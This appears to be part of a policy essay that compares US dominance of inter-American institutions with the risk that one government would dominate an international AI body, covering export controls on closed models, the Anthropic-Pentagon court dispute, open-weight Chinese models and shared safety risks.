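Access to a closed AI model can end within hours, much faster than the trade threats of 1890 took effect. President Harrison needed an act of Congress to threaten duties on his neighbours' sugar and coffee, and he imposed them two years later. If Washington cut off Brazil's access to American AI after a quarrel, chips already installed in a Brazilian data centre would keep working, but a hospital that used an American model over the internet would lose it at once.

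An AI body that gave its members access to frontier models, or tested those models remotely, would face the same danger whatever its charter promised. A government might hesitate to cut off access, because the June order also cut off American customers and gave foreign ones a reason to find other suppliers. But members could not be sure it would hesitate, and that could make them vote more cautiously. Access to models raises the risk of dominance by one government more than any other difference from the inter-American case.

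### Governments and their own laboratories

Private companies had interests in the inter-American system too, as United Fruit did in Guatemala. In frontier AI, however, companies own most of what an international body would want to test. A government has to persuade or compel them before it can offer other countries access, and it may need to do the same to deny access. If companies could resist, other members might gain some protection.

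Anthropic resisted the Pentagon, seeking assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger government systems. In June, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out the odd result that Washington was treating Anthropic as too dangerous for the government to use while treating its models as too dangerous for foreigners.

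The courts have disagreed about the government's powers. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

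The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI developer, since all of them can influence their own models. A US laboratory that wanted to share a model with international inspectors against the government's wishes would have to consider the effect on its government business. It could go to court, but the model might be obsolete before the case ended. When the government restricted foreign access in June, Anthropic complied immediately and negotiated instead of suing.

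Chinese laboratories probably have less room to refuse. Graylin reports that DeepSeek, one of the best known, is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier. Their need for foreign customers limits Beijing's control, but it is unlikely to stop Beijing from keeping out a foreign inspector.

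Private ownership of frontier AI therefore only slightly lowers the risk that one government will dominate an international AI body. It also gives companies a reason to seek control of the body themselves, perhaps by pressing their government for standards that suit their products.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models offer better protection, because no government can switch off a copy that already runs on someone else's computers. Chatham House cites a report that users have downloaded Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba almost a billion times. It also notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in July, ranked third on one index of leading models in August. In mid-2026, a country could therefore avoid a closed American model without accepting a poor substitute.

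A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even with each compressed to half a byte, one copy would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about ten H200 chips. A university could run one copy, but a service for millions of people would need far more chips. US chip controls could limit how widely Brazil used a Chinese model that it had downloaded for free.

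Those controls might also affect whether China can keep producing such models. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice that Washington's November rule is meant to stop. If the rule works, it could weaken one of the main alternatives for countries that want to avoid dependence on the United States.

The Chinese government could restrict the models too. Journalists have reported that officials discussed this, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure. Graylin suggests that the laboratory heads may not know about the plans, that officials may disagree, or that the proposed restriction may be narrower than a general ban.

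Commercial pressure may matter as much as government policy in deciding whether Chinese models stay open. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who contributed to CEIAS's discussion of WAICO, argues that Chinese laboratories make little profit from models that anyone can use for free. They might close their best models for commercial reasons even if Beijing wanted them open. Countries would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would soon be outdated, and the countries would then depend on China for the next version.

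Open weights also limit what an international body can do for safety. If its testers found a serious danger in a downloaded model, neither they nor the developer could recall every copy. This protects Brazil from being cut off, but it would make the body's decisions harder to enforce.

### The pace of change

The members of the Washington organisation waited six years for a share in running it, 33 for the right to elect its chairman and 55 for a chairman who was not American. By contrast, US rules on AI exports changed at least six times between January 2025 and November 2026. The government created a worldwide licensing system for chips, announced its end, opened some sales to China, restricted foreign use of two models, lifted that restriction and added the five countries. The worldwide system had still not formally ended in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license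 review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

Slow reform is therefore more dangerous for AI. A member that wins an equal say in ten years may find that the important decisions about frontier models have already been made. Ordinary diplomatic habits, such as postponing a difficult subject to the next conference, would favour whichever state was ahead.

But speed can also help the weaker members, because dissatisfied states can create a new forum much faster than the Latin American republics did. Governments signed WAICO's treaty less than a year after China proposed it. The leading state can also lose its lead, as Chinese models have come close to the best American ones. No Latin American economy came close to matching the United States in the twentieth century.

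Ikenberry's theory suggests that a government that expected to be overtaken would have reason to accept limits that would later bind its rival too. It would have less reason if it expected its AI to speed up its own research and so extend its lead. On balance, AI's faster pace seems to raise the risk that the body comes to serve one government, because the leading state can change its export rules in a day while the other members need a conference to respond.

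### A danger that the leading state shares

US troops occupied Nicaragua and Haiti for years at little risk to people in the United States. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, could harm both Americans and Chinese, whichever country built it, if it helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developers' control. The US and Chinese governments therefore both have a selfish reason to want accurate tests, even of models made by their own companies.

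In the Americas, the United States gained from controlling disease in neighbouring countries, so it had less reason to use the Pan American Health Organization against them.

Rivals can also agree on safety without trusting each other. Graylin mentions the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. People at the Shanghai conference proposed a similar approach for AI, with a common vocabulary for accidents, shared tests and rules for reporting. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* cites a Chinese research institute that lists subjects on which co-operation is feasible, including the risk that models could help build biological weapons.

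Countries that face the same danger may still judge it differently. Chinese regulators pay little attention to AI escaping human control, so Graylin expects more progress on stopping criminals from misusing it. Several Chinese laboratories told him that US chip controls reduced safety by leaving them less computing power for tests. The laboratories have an obvious interest in getting more chips, but their argument is plausible, and a body that included both the US and China would have to decide whether it is right.

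The leading state may also use the danger to justify its own control. At Caracas in 1954, the United States presented communism as a threat to the whole hemisphere, and several governments thought it was exaggerating. The June order on Anthropic's models responded to a real security concern, but it still let one government decide which foreigners could use them. Shared danger makes a body less likely to hide a serious fault for its leading member, but it does much less to stop that member from deciding alone who gets the benefits.

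### What carries over

The most useful lesson from the Americas is that pressure often comes from outside the organisation. The United States made its tariff threats of 1890 under its own law, and it grants chip licences the same way, so no international council has a vote on them. Members of an AI body could therefore be afraid to use their votes even if its voting rules were excellent.

Convenience is likely to influence the founders' choices again. The Washington office formed its board from envoys already in the city, and the founders of an AI body may likewise find it natural to rent computing in the leading state and borrow testers from that state's laboratories. These choices would make it easier for that state to dominate the body, even if nobody planned it.

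Military force would give the leading state much less influence over an AI body than it gave the United States in the Caribbean. US marines could land in the Dominican Republic within days, but the United States could not use troops to make Japan or Germany accept the result of an AI test. An AI body's members would also include governments from several continents, many of them richer and farther from the leading state than the small Caribbean republics. The history of US interventions is therefore a poor guide to how a worldwide AI body would behave.

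### How much one region's history can show

Even a sceptic who accepts all these comparisons could object that one region's history cannot support a forecast. The United States in 1890 was an unusual power with unusually weak neighbours. The case is also well known because people suspected US control, so it was not chosen at random.

The objection is right about probabilities. Someone with no idea how often leading states dominate international bodies might treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. One clear example of dominance would raise their average estimate from 50% to 67%, but the middle 95% of the probability would still be spread from about 16% to 99%. The inter-American case is weaker evidence than that, because the OAS votes do not clearly show dominance and nobody picked the case at random.

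Inter-American history is more useful for testing safeguards than for predicting outcomes, because a single case can show that a safeguard may fail. Electing the chairman of the Pan American Union did not soon put someone from outside the United States in the post, and equal votes in the OAS did not stop the US invasion of Panama. Anyone who relies on an elected chair or equal votes to protect the members of an AI body should be able to explain why those rules would work better there.

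As in the inter-American case, the United States had advantages at the IMF and Intelsat that the voting rules did not fully reflect. But it was also the leading member of both organisations, so this evidence may be specific to American power. The main comparison for China is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, whose record is still short. The historical case for safeguards is therefore stronger for a US-led AI body than for a Chinese-led one, where members have less experience to guide them.
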